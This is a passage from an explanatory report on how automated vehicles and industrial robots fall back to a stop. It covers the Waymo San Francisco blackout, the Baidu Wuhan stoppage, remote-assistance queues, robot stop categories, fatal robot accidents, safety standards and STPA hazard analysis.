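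The UN drafted a parallel global technical regulation. China's representative said in January 2026 that the national regulation China is writing builds on that draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

The European Union's rules, which have applied since 2022, are the most specific about where a vehicle should stop. During a minimal risk maneuver, a driverless vehicle must stop "in the safest possible place", taking traffic and the road into account, and signal its intention to other road users, for example with its hazard lights. After a crash, the vehicle must aim to stop and perform a minimal risk maneuver, which doesn't clearly rule out a pullover like Cruise's. The rules cover vehicles on predefined routes or in predefined areas and limit registrations to 1,500 a year for each type. In March 2026,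 the European Commission cleared the way for unlimited numbers of cars that park themselves. Such a car may leave its minimal risk condition when a driver switches it to manual mode and drives it away.

For approval in the EU, the manufacturer submits a hazard analysis, which the authority checks with tests. Inspectors simulate a fault in an individual unit and watch how the vehicle responds. They also check what happens when the connection fails or the remote operator is absent. The tests should also confirm that the vehicle doesn't block its lane by performing too many minimal risk maneuvers.

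Two weaknesses remain. The template for the approval certificate has an entry for how the vehicle behaved "under single failure". A test with one steady fault would have missed the A330's flaw, which appeared only when the same data unit produced two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart, and the Boeing 777's, which appeared only when two accelerometers had failed. The minimum list of driving tests includes a lane change during a minimal risk maneuver, for vehicles that can make one, but no test dedicated to where the vehicle stops. An authority can add such a test, and would need to in order to see for itself whether a car chooses the safest possible place to stop near a tunnel or a level crossing.

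## What happens when a whole fleet falls back at once?

Remote operators find it hard to decide what to do with even one stranded car. During a blackout on 20 December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis got stuck nearly 1,600 times in San Francisco. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan. One stopped car would have caused a short delay, but so many at once blocked main roads and left passengers and police struggling to reach anyone who could help.

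### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, so the car stops, waits its turn and crosses. Sometimes the car first sends remote staff a request to confirm that it may go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the company introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

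The checks had a sensible purpose, because police directed traffic by hand at some junctions that day, and a car that follows the four-way-stop rule there may do the wrong thing.

The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, covered a hearing that city supervisors held on 2 March 2026. Waymo's Chinmay Jain testified that the cars handled the early stages of the blackout without many problems. As the outage continued into the evening, more cars reached dark signals and requested confirmation, the answers came more slowly, and some cars stayed stopped at junctions. But Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, said the trouble began "almost immediately". Waymo has not published a timeline that would settle when it began.

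Waymo says in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator for robotaxi services, that it suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking its cars or recalling them to the depot. It told the hearing that it had not immediately cancelled trips in progress because its protocol was to take riders to their destinations.

The main figures come from Waymo itself and from the hearing, which SFCTA, the county transportation authority, also summarised.

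| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| More than 7,000 | Dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed that day | Waymo's public account |
| 1,593 | Stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help | Waymo's filing with the state |
| Just over 800 | Cars that entered the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m. | A Waymo spokesperson, in The Voice of San Francisco |
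| At least 63 | Cases in which someone had to retrieve a car by hand | SFCTA's summary of the hearing |
| 40 minutes | Delay to an ambulance | SFCTA's summary of the hearing |
| 31 calls, one with 53 minutes on hold | The city's attempts to reach Waymo's hotline for first responders | Carroll's testimony |

These figures are consistent. Waymo reported in its filing that more than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on and the rest with manual retrieval, and 63 retrievals is just under 4 percent of 1,593 stops. The total counts stops, although SFCTA describes "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" as stalled. The roughly 800 cars in the area averaged about two stops each.

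The 7,000 crossings and 1,593 stops overlap, so they aren't separate counts of successes and failures. A car that waited five minutes at a dark signal and then crossed would presumably be counted in both. There was roughly one long stop for every four or five crossings, but some of the stops may have happened away from dark signals, behind another stalled car.

The total also doesn't show how long the cars blocked the road, because a two-minute stop counts the same as an hour-long one. Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long the blockages lasted. In January it had refused to tell the state regulator even how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*.

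At least three cars directly obstructed emergency services. They delayed the ambulance and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Three is a tiny share of 1,593, but a stopped car does far more harm when it blocks a fire engine.

City staff waited more than 50 minutes on Waymo's hotline to get the cars moved. During that wait, Mayor Daniel Lurie reached the company's executives directly. Bilal Mahmood, the supervisor who called the hearing, said the law requires an answer within 30 seconds. Waymo said the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed its answers on the hotline. This was a common-cause failure, because the blackout both stopped the cars and tied up the service that the city needed to get them moved.

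### How a precaution became a queue

Waymo has about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is one agent for every 43 cars, which is enough if the cars need help at different times. If each car needed an agent 1 percent of the time, an average of 30 agents would be busy. More than 70 cars would practically never need help at once if their problems were unrelated, but a blackout can cause problems for many cars at the same time.

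A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly a queue can then build up. Seventy reviewers who take 30 seconds over each request can clear 140 requests a minute. If 160 arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute and reaches 1,200 after an hour. A new request then waits almost nine minutes while the reviewers clear the backlog.

| Requests per minute | Backlog after one hour | Wait for a new request |
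|---|---|---|
| 130 | None that lasts | Seconds |
| 150 | 600 | 4.3 minutes |
| 160 | 1,200 | 8.6 minutes |
| 180 | 2,400 | 17.1 minutes |

From the first row to the third, requests rise by less than a quarter, but the wait grows from seconds to almost nine minutes. A company that watches its response times would see little change until it had nearly run out of capacity. The backlog also outlasts the surge. If requests drop back from 160 to 130 a minute, the reviewers can reduce the backlog by only ten a minute and need two hours to clear it.

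The table is based on requests arriving at a constant rate. In a real fleet, a car waiting for an answer doesn't send new requests, so the queue grows more slowly than the table shows and can't contain more cars than the fleet has.

Delays can also lengthen the queue, because after nine minutes the view a car sent for review may be out of date. If one answer in eight comes too late to use and the car has to ask again, the 70 reviewers settle only about 122 cases a minute, so even 130 requests a minute are too many. If one pool of staff serves every city, a blackout in San Francisco also slows answers everywhere else. Waymo was operating in 15 American cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

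The order in which staff answer requests also matters. Smith noticed some robotaxis blocking others in images from the blackout. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, they may give permission to a car that can't move because the one in front is still waiting. Smith suspected that robotaxi companies are generally poor at sorting and reassigning requests when there are too many, which can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, similarly called the blackout an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

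At the hearing, Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify relying on operators in the Philippines, where about half of its agents work. Distance probably contributed little to the delays. Waymo's *Advice not control* gives the typical one-way delay as about 150 milliseconds for its American centers and 250 for those abroad. An extra tenth of a second is negligible when a car waits for minutes, so the number of agents mattered far more than their location.

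The confirmation check was a fallback routine for junctions where the software was uncertain, and it failed in a large outage. As with Amazon's web servers in 2001, each car's action was reasonable by itself, but harm came from all the cars drawing on the same limited resource.

### The Wuhan stoppage

Baidu, a Chinese technology company, runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go. On 31 March 2026, its cars began to stop in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

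In a statement the next day, the police said that numerous cars had stopped and could not move because of a "system failure", and that the investigation was continuing. They said that passengers had got out safely and nobody was hurt. The figure of at least 100 cars comes from a traffic officer in a video published by the news outlet The Paper (Li and Woo, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, Reuters).

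Passenger Lu Guanggu's robotaxi stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road, Wang reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Customer service didn't answer, and after about half an hour an automated message gave a "network issue" as the cause. The doors opened, but Lu stayed inside because of the heavy traffic. A trip that should have taken about 20 minutes took nearly two hours.

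Another passenger's screen showed a fault in the driving system and a message that help would arrive within five minutes. Nobody had come after ten, but the emergency button connected the passenger within seconds to an agent, who also blamed the network, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that the system hung up each time a third passenger pressed the button.

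Most of the press settled on the explanation that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers and stopped as a precaution. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication breakdown was more likely than a failure of the driving software, because so many cars stopped at once. TechNode cited unnamed analysts for the idea of a "safe stop" mechanism, which they thought either a communication problem or a software flaw could have triggered. By July, 凤凰网科技's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) presented the lost connection and the resulting stop as established fact, without naming a source.

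A lost connection fits the timing and the messages about the network, but a failed server or a faulty software update could also stop 100 cars at once. Customer service staff may have been repeating a standard phrase. On 2 April, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised that the authorities would publish their findings. In late July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause, according to *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star. FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu had still not explained the cause or said what it had fixed.

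If the press explanation is correct, the broken link triggered the stop and also cut off the remote staff who could have moved the cars. Hiring more staff might have shortened the queue in San Francisco, but it would have done little for cars that nobody could reach. Those cars needed to be able to leave the road by themselves, and Zhu said they should ideally have pulled over. Lu's car left the main carriageway after its emergency system finally responded, which suggests that it had been able to drive and was standing in traffic because it lacked an instruction. This is one passenger's account, however, and the other cars may not have been in the same condition.

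Stopping in lane is also riskier when many cars do it together. In the earlier invented example, a car that stopped for half an hour in a busy lane had about a 0.9 percent chance of causing a collision. If 100 cars do this in one evening, the chance of at least one collision is about 60 percent. In Wuhan, some cars stood for much longer than half an hour, and TechNode reported multiple rear-end collisions.

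### How regulators responded

Baidu suspended its service throughout Wuhan the next day. In April, China stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (*China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, The Star, 2026). Companies could not add cars, start new tests or expand to other cities. Three national agencies called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told them to review their own safety arrangements.

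The review ended in late June, and permits gradually resumed. In early August, passengers could book Apollo Go cars again in some outer districts of Wuhan. On 18 August the service updated its terms of use, which now list network failures, lost communications and power cuts as known risks that a rider accepts by ordering a car.

China also issued its first mandatory safety standard for conditional and high automation, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July. It takes effect in July 2027 and specifies when and how a car must perform a minimal risk maneuver, according to 央视新闻's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). The June draft directly addressed the failure that the press suspected in Wuhan. According to 凤凰网科技's July commentary, it required a car to handle the situation with its onboard system when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. Work on the standard had begun in 2025, so it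 was not simply a reaction to Wuhan.

Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration cars, in force since 30 October, require a company to send staff to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes, according to the guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). The company also needs one remote safety officer per car by default, or one for every three cars with approval. Waymo has far fewer remote staff per car, at one to 43, but its agents only respond to requests from the cars and do not monitor them continuously.

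The 15-minute limit is much harder to meet when many cars stop together. A company with ten recovery crews can easily send one to a single stranded car. If 100 cars were stranded, each crew would have to handle ten, and most would wait far longer than 15 minutes unless the company could call in more people.

The American response was slower. San Francisco cannot regulate robotaxis because that authority lies with the state. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026), which compared the two countries in May, reported that the United States had no federal safety law for automated vehicles. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argued that the blackout showed the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*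 (2025).

### Why tests of a single car miss this failure

Suppose engineers drive one car up to a traffic light that has lost power, and repeat the test 1,000 times. Each time, the car requests confirmation, a reviewer answers within half a minute, and the car crosses safely. The routine works for a single car. Whether it fails depends on how many other cars are requesting confirmation at the same time, and the test never varies that number.

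Experience on the road can mislead a company in the same way. Waymo's checks had worked in smaller outages, and each of those outages would have added to the company's confidence, but none had pushed the system to its capacity. The 1,593 stops in December shared one cause, so they are closer to one observation of a fleet under stress than to 1,593 separate observations of a car.

A single-car test can still find part of the problem. European approval tests already include cutting a vehicle's connection to see how it responds. If a lost connection did cause the Wuhan stoppage, a test like this could have shown that the car stops in its lane, but not that emergency calls would go unanswered when 100 cars stopped at once.

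To find out what happens when a whole fleet falls back at once, a company has to test the cars and their support staff together. It could replay the requests for help from 800 cars in a blackout while a normal shift of reviewers tries to answer them, and measure the longest wait. It could also cut the connection to every car in a simulated city and count the blocked junctions. The tests need to include the hotline and the recovery crews, because demand on them rises at the same time as demand on the reviewers.

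### What Waymo changed

Three days after the blackout, Waymo announced a software update that would give its cars information about regional outages. At the March hearing, Jain said the company could now message the whole fleet, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, ABC7).

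This reduces the number of requests, which is probably more effective than adding reviewers to answer them. In the queue example, a message that made three-quarters of the checks unnecessary would cut 160 requests a minute to 40, which 20 reviewers could handle.

It also has weaknesses. A blackout that disables mobile phone masts could prevent the message from reaching the cars. Someone at Waymo, or some software, has to recognise the outage early enough. And because the message removes a human check from many cars at once, any mistake in how they handle dark signals could affect all of them. If the cars misread a police officer's hand signals, for example, fewer reviewers would be looking at the scene to notice.

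Waymo also told the supervisors that it had given its hotline dispatchers more training and created a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, Waymo incident manager Sam Cooper said the company now keeps a line to the city open during large-scale events. Waymo declined to say when it would have more capacity to respond.

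The best-documented mass stoppages of Waymo cars since then had other causes. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of them in San Francisco's Presidio district, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). The dark-signal update could not have helped there, but the incident shows that cars can run down their batteries while they wait, after which even a prompt answer from remote staff can't get them moving.

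Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that a storm flooded streets in the city on 18 November, and that several robotaxis caused traffic jams when they could not get through. The storm tested whether Waymo would withdraw its cars sooner, but it did not test the new behavior at dark signals either. The company said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, and it paused the service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. But one car still blocked the flooded junction of Oak and Cole Streets, and another broke down on Bayshore Boulevard. A company has hours to take its cars off the road before a storm, but a substation fire comes without warning, so most of the fleet will probably be in traffic when the signals go dark in the next blackout.

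## Can stopping an industrial robot hurt someone?

Most fallback routines for industrial robots end in a stop, but a stopped robot can drop its load, keep someone pinned, or start again while a worker is within reach. American investigators have documented deaths in which a robot pinned someone or restarted too soon. The danger is less obvious than with a robotaxi, which can obstruct traffic when it stops, because an industrial robot usually works behind a fence and stopping it seems only to interrupt production.

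### Emergency stops and protective stops

An *emergency stop* begins when a person presses a button or pulls a cord because something has gone wrong. A *protective stop* begins automatically when a gate switch, light curtain or laser scanner detects someone entering the robot's area. An ABB robot manual, *Protective stop and emergency stop*, gives presence-sensing devices as an example of what can trigger a protective stop.

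Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* calls the emergency stop a complementary measure, not a safeguard. It works only if someone notices the danger and can reach the button, and a person pinned by a robot arm often can't.

Either kind of stop can cut the power sooner, later or not at all. IEC 60204-1, a standard for machines' electrical equipment, defines three *stop categories*. The descriptions of power and motion below are based on Universal Robots, a robot arm manufacturer, and its *Glossary*. The last two columns follow from the mechanics of a typical electric arm, whose brakes close when the power goes off.

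| Category | Power to the motors | Moving arm | Held load | Person already caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut at once | Each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its path | May fall if the gripper loses power too | The motors stop pushing, but the brakes can lock the arm in place |
| 1 | Cut once the arm is still | Slows down along its path | Stays held during the stop, but may fall afterwards | The arm may press harder as it slows, and then the brakes lock it |
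| 2 | Stays on | Slows down under control, then holds its position | Stays held | The motors hold the arm against the person |

A Category 0 stop depends least on working software, so it is the natural choice after a fault in the controls. It also adjusts least to the robot's surroundings.

Manufacturers assign the stop categories differently. Universal Robots uses category 1 for its emergency stop and category 2 when a safeguard detects someone. ABB's protective inputs trigger category 0 or 1. So a rescuer who knows only that a robot is in a protective stop can't tell whether its motors are still powered.

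This matters when someone tries to push the arm away. In Rainbow Robotics' version of category 2, the controller holds the arm's position and switches to category 0 if the arm moves. A rescuer who shifted the arm slightly could cause the brakes to lock with the person still underneath. On a Doosan robot, pushing the arm after a protective stop instead makes the robot resume its task, if the user has enabled the "Nudge" function and the tool is inside a zone set up for collaborative work. A trapped person who struggles also pushes the arm, so the designer has to be sure that the controller can distinguish this from a deliberate nudge.

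### How far away the sensor has to be

No arm stops instantly. A scanner or light curtain must therefore detect people far enough away for the robot to stop before they reach it. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula from the 2024 edition of that standard:

*S* = (*K* × *T*) + *D*<sub>DS</sub> + *Z*

*S* is the minimum distance between the safeguard and the danger zone. *K* is the speed at which a person approaches, 1.6 metres per second for walking or 2 metres per second for a reaching hand or arm. *T* is the total time from detection until the dangerous motion ends, including the reaction times of the sensor and controller. *D*<sub>DS</sub> is how far someone can reach past the safeguard before it detects them, and *Z* is any extra margin the installation needs.

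If a robot takes 0.5 seconds to stop, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the scanner must be at least that far away, plus the allowances. If worn brakes raise the stopping time to 0.7 seconds, the person covers 1.12 metres, and a scanner placed correctly at installation is now 32 centimetres too close.

Suppose the sensor and controller take 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm is moving at 1.5 metres per second. The brakes once needed 0.4 seconds to stop it and now need 0.6. Ignoring the allowances, the person arrives after 0.5 seconds, when the brakes have been working for 0.4. If the arm slows evenly, it is still moving at 0.5 metres per second and will travel another 5 centimetres, enough to trap a hand against a fixture.

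A simple check would miss this problem, because the robot still stops whenever someone opens the gate or steps in front of the scanner. Only measuring the stopping time would reveal it. According to Drives and Controls, engineers who set *T* by measurement use the highest of ten results. This allows for variation between stops on that day, but not for wear over the following years, so the robot's owner has to repeat the measurement.

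The 2025 standard for robot cells still cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 rather than the newer one. Both editions multiply approach speed by stopping time, so worn brakes have the same effect under either.

### Arms and loads that drop

The formula assumes that the danger ends when the robot stops. ISO 13855 does not cover falls due to gravity or the failure of mechanical parts (ISO, 2024), so a correctly placed scanner may not protect people from a falling load.

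An arm can drop a little in any stop that cuts the power, because its brakes need a moment to close. An object falling freely drops about 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second and 20 centimetres in two tenths. Friction in the gears slows the arm's fall, but the arm will keep sinking if the brakes can no longer hold its weight.

Stopping a robot can make it drop its load, even if the arm stays still. A gripper that uses suction or an electromagnet needs continuous power to hold a load, but a spring can keep a gripper closed without power. Cutting power to the motors doesn't always cut power to the gripper, so whether the load falls also depends on how the cell's builder wired the two.

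When an industrial robot stops, it should keep its grip if it is holding a heavy part above someone's head, but not if the gripper has closed on someone's hand. A fixed routine has to treat both cases the same way unless it can detect the hand.

### Pinned by a robot that had stopped moving

On 21 July 1984, a 34-year-old operator at an American die-casting plant entered the area of a running hydraulic robot, possibly to clean scrap metal off the floor. The robot pinned him against a steel pole. According to the *Fatal Accident Summary Report* from NIOSH, the US government's workplace safety research institute, the robot stalled when it hit him but kept pressing on his chest.

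A colleague nearby heard an air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before going to look. Other workers then tried to move the robot with its teach pendant, the handheld controller used to program it, but gave up. The director of manufacturing freed him with a pendant from another robot. *Working with robots* (Etherton and Collins, 1990) reported that he had been pinned for about 30 minutes by then. He died five days later.

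There was no autopsy, but NIOSH recorded no physical signs of crushing, and X-rays of his bones and organs were negative. This suggests that sustained pressure killed him rather than the impact. If so, a faster release might have saved him.

A second death, in October 1986, supports this. A robot at a car-parts plant knocked a 51-year-old operator onto a conveyor while making a normal programmed move, then pressed down on his chest. The autopsy found that he had suffocated from the pressure and had eight broken ribs. The same robot had hit him on the head ten months earlier.

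Opening a gate to either cell would have stopped automatic operation, but the men could get in through unguarded openings in the perimeter. No stop routine ran in either case, so neither death was a misfire. Each arm met an obstacle it couldn't push aside, and the robots had no fallback for an arm that fails to finish its move.

The second employer added a rule that the system would cut the drive power if a programmed movement stopped or took longer than its allotted time. This is sensible, since a robot that repeats the same movement all day should take about the same time for it. But it solves only half the problem, because cutting the power stops the arm from pushing but doesn't lift it.

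In both accidents, rescuers moved the robot with a teach pendant, which uses the robot's own drive. An automatic power cut could have prevented this until someone restored the power. Rescuers would then have needed another way to move the arm, such as releasing its brakes by hand, which can let a heavy arm sink further onto the person if nobody supports it.

The controller could instead back the arm out the way it came, which was presumably clear a moment earlier. This would probably free most people pinned in front of an arm, but it could hit a rescuer who has stepped in behind it. The controller would also have to detect a trapped person, or at least a blocked movement, while the controls still work.

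The steel pole in the 1984 accident was a safety device that the company had installed to keep the arm from swinging into the aisle if the controls failed. The pole created the gap in which the robot trapped the operator. The company removed it afterwards.

### Restarting with someone within reach

After the 1984 death, NIOSH recommended teaching workers: "If the robot is stopped, don't assume that it will remain stopped." In December 2015, a driverless forklift killed a worker at a water-bottling plant in Washington State after stopping as its designers intended.

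The forklift stopped and sounded an alarm because its sensors had detected an obstacle. Washington State FACE Program's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), which rests on preliminary data, concludes that the obstacle was probably a strip of plastic wrap stuck to the vehicle's forks. The worker, a 45-year-old dock coordinator, apparently bent or knelt under the raised forks to pull it off. As soon as the plastic was removed, the forklift resumed its task and the descending forks crushed him. A colleague found him slumped over the vehicle, which began to move again before the colleague could press the emergency stop.

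The stop was arguably a false activation, because a forklift doesn't need to stop for a strip of plastic. The danger came from how the stop ended. The designers had assumed the vehicle could safely move once its sensors no longer detected an obstacle, but the man was probably outside the area the sensors covered. The fallback on Qantas 72 also returned to normal operation without checking that it was safe to do so.

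An automatic restart makes sense when a pedestrian crosses in front of a forklift and walks on, but it is much more dangerous when someone has to remove the obstacle by hand, because that person is right beside the machine. The manufacturer's manual told workers to press the emergency stop first, which would keep the vehicle still until someone reset it. Their safety therefore depended on remembering an extra step for a minor nuisance that, according to colleagues, happened often.

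The investigators recommended more training and spot checks. These may help, but requiring a manual reset after any obstacle that doesn't move away by itself would protect people who forget.

Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator at the car-parts maker Ajin USA in Alabama, also died after entering a stopped machine to clear a minor fault. In June 2016 the assembly line stopped, and she went into a robot cell because of a sensor fault (Claims Journal, 2016, citing the federal workplace safety agency OSHA). Three colleagues went in with her (U.S. Department of Labor, 2023). A robot restarted abruptly and crushed her.

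Nobody in the cell had carried out *lockout*, which means switching off a machine's energy supply and securing the switch so that nobody can turn it back on. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*, workers entered cells without lockout at least five times in front of their supervisors in the 15 minutes before the accident, and supervisors did so themselves twice. Ajin pleaded guilty to a wilful safety violation and had to pay a $500,000 fine and $1 million to Elsea's estate.

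The Justice Department's account focuses on the missing lockout and does not explain what triggered the restart. If clearing the fault removed the last condition keeping the line stopped, the mechanism was the same as the forklift's. A remote command or a colleague at a control panel could equally have started the robot. Each cause would need a different technical fix, but lockout would have protected her in every case.

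False activations make lockout harder to enforce. Suppose a line stops 20 times in a shift because of minor sensor faults, and each lockout takes three minutes. Following the rule takes an hour of production time per shift, so both workers and supervisors have a reason to skip it. Each unnecessary stop also sends someone into the cell. More reliable sensors would therefore reduce the danger even if the restart routine stayed the same.

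### What the robot standard covers

Rules against automatic restarts date back to at least 1986. Etherton and Collins quote that year's American robot standard, under which a robot could return to automatic operation only after someone had closed the gate and then deliberately used the restart controls. The second step was needed because a worker can close the gate without noticing a colleague inside.

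The current international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has two parts, the first of which covers the robot itself. Its published table of contents (ISO, 2025) lists separate clauses for emergency, protective and normal stops, for unexpected start-up, and for the interlock and reset that control a restart. Another clause covers moving the robot without drive power, which rescuers need to do when the motors are off. The topics listed for the instruction handbook also include this.

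Part 2 of the standard (ISO, 2025) covers the complete cell, including its fence, gripper and other machines. It has clauses on preventing people from being trapped inside the safeguarded space and on protecting them from an unexpected restart. The standard therefore treats freeing trapped people and restarting the cell as matters of design as well as training.

The new standard will take years to affect most factories. Part 1 does not apply to robots made before its publication in February 2025, according to the Slovak edition, ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-1* (2025). European countries have until March 2027 to withdraw conflicting national standards.

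The standard also leaves out some machines with the same weaknesses. Part 2 excludes forklift trucks, and neither part covers the hazards that arise when a robot travels on a mobile platform. The standard therefore would not have covered the accident in Washington.

### Robots that need power to stand

A two-legged robot stays upright only by constantly adjusting its joints, so a category 0 stop can make it fall over. If its joints lock and it topples like a rigid, uniform pole of height *L*, its head hits the floor at a speed of √(3*gL*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a robot 1.7 metres tall, that is about 7 metres per second, or 25 km/h. If its joints go limp, it will crumple and probably hit the floor more slowly, but could still injure anyone beside it.

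In a category 2 stop, the robot could stay standing, but it may have to shift its weight or take a step if someone bumps into it, so people nearby can't count on it to stay still. A category 1 stop could let it kneel or sit before the power is cut. This is probably the best option for a robot with no faults, but its joints, balance sensors and software must keep working until it is down, and a fault in one of these may be the reason for the stop.

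Designers therefore face the same compromise as with a driverless car that has to reach the shoulder, because more of the machine has to be working for it to reach the safer final state. They can limit the harm by keeping people out of the area where the robot could fall. For a robot 1.7 metres tall, that area extends at least 1.7 metres from its feet in every direction, which defeats much of the purpose of a machine built to work in spaces designed for people.

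ISO is writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", including legged and wheeled ones. It was a working draft in June 2025 and a committee draft under review a year later, a stage that normally leaves further rounds of voting before publication. DIN lists a parallel European project, *prEN ISO 25785-1*, which began in January 2026. In mid-2026, manufacturers of balancing robots therefore had no finished international standard written to address falls.

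### What the accident records leave out

Few public reports record how a robot's stop behaved. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* lists 20 accidents between January 2019 and February 2024 under the keyword "robot", nine of them fatal, including one death from natural causes. The one-line titles mention crushed heads, broken legs and amputated fingers, but not whether a stop ran, how long it took or what ended it.

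Even OSHA's longer summaries can be brief. *Employee crushed to death by activated robot* describes a 1994 death in four sentences. A man holding the robot's controls apparently activated it while bending over a wheel, and it pinned him against the wheel. The summary does not mention any attempt to stop the robot or free him.

Researchers at NIOSH and in Washington State point out in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) that American injury data have no standard code for robot accidents and no detailed account of how each one happened.

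Even a thorough accident report may contain nothing about the effects of stopping the robot, because in many accidents nothing triggered a stop. In Michigan in 2001, a robot that moved along an overhead frame killed a man who had climbed onto a moulding machine, apparently to look for tools. Opening the operator gate would have stopped the robot, but he had climbed up somewhere else, according to MIFACE's *Mold Setter’s Head Struck By a Cycling Single-side Gantry Robot*.

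The records therefore show that a bad release or restart can kill, but not how often this happens. They also can't show which stop category causes the fewest injuries, because nobody files an accident report when a stop works. To compare the categories, investigators would need the controller's log for each accident and the number of times each category of stop had run without harm.

Investigators also tend to concentrate on the victim or the employer. NIOSH wrote that the victim's behaviour may have been the main factor in the 1984 accident, although the robot had pressed on his chest for half an hour. Both men in the 1980s accidents had broken a rule, which explains why they were within a robot's reach but not why it took so long to free them.

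None of the accidents described here involved a dropped load or a falling two-legged robot. The reasons to take both hazards seriously are the mechanics involved and the fact that ISO is writing rules for machines that have to balance.

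## How can designers find the dangerous contexts before release?

Engineers can't learn about a dangerous context from accident records until someone has been hurt. To find such contexts earlier, they analyze a routine on paper, test it in staged emergencies, and use computers to search for situations in which it fails.

### When every component works as designed

Engineers traditionally look for danger with a *failure modes and effects analysis*, in which they list every component of a machine, the ways it can fail, and what each failure would do to the whole machine. This works well for a burst brake hose or a dead sensor. It would probably have missed the flaw in Cruise's pullover, because Exponent found no faulty component that could have contributed to that crash. The stall warning on Air France 447 also stopped as its designers had specified.

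Thomas (2018), an engineer at MIT, instead treats accidents as control problems. A *controller*, which can be software or a person, sends commands to a machine and receives feedback from its sensors. It chooses each command using a *process model*, its internal picture of the machine and its surroundings. If that picture is wrong, an accident can happen even though every part works. Cruise's software, for example, had a process model that wrongly placed the pedestrian at the side of the car.

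Whether a command is safe depends on the context. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* describes a hazardous command in four parts: the controller, the command, whether the controller gives or withholds it, and the context. In its example, a train operator gives the command to open the doors while the train is moving. The same command is harmless when the train is stopped at a platform.

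### Analyzing the command to pull over

*Systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, explain in full, turns this idea into a procedure. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, gives four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who commands what and who receives which feedback.
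3. For each command, ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Work out what could lead the controller to do this.

For the command "pull over after a collision", the main loss is a death or injury. One hazard is that the car moves while someone is under it or caught on it. Another is that it stands where other traffic can't avoid it. In the control structure, the collision software commands the driving software, and remote staff may be able to intervene. The third step could then produce a table like this:

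| How the command could be unsafe | Example of a context | What the design would need |
|---|---|---|
| Given | Someone is lying under the car | A check that the space around and beneath the car is clear |
| Withheld | The car is on a level crossing or in a fast motorway lane | A way to move off despite the collision |
| Given too early | The person it hit is still falling | A wait until the software knows where everyone nearby is |
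| Given too late | Bystanders have knelt beside the car to help | A new check just before the car moves |
| Stopped too soon | The car halts across a bicycle lane | A clear route to the stopping place before it sets off |
| Continued too long | The car drags someone while it looks for a space | Detection of unexpected resistance, followed by an immediate stop |

The rows for commands given, given too early, given too late and continued too long all show the need for some check for a person under or beside the car. The dangers in the other two rows are reasons to move and keep moving, so designers still have to decide which danger takes priority on which road.

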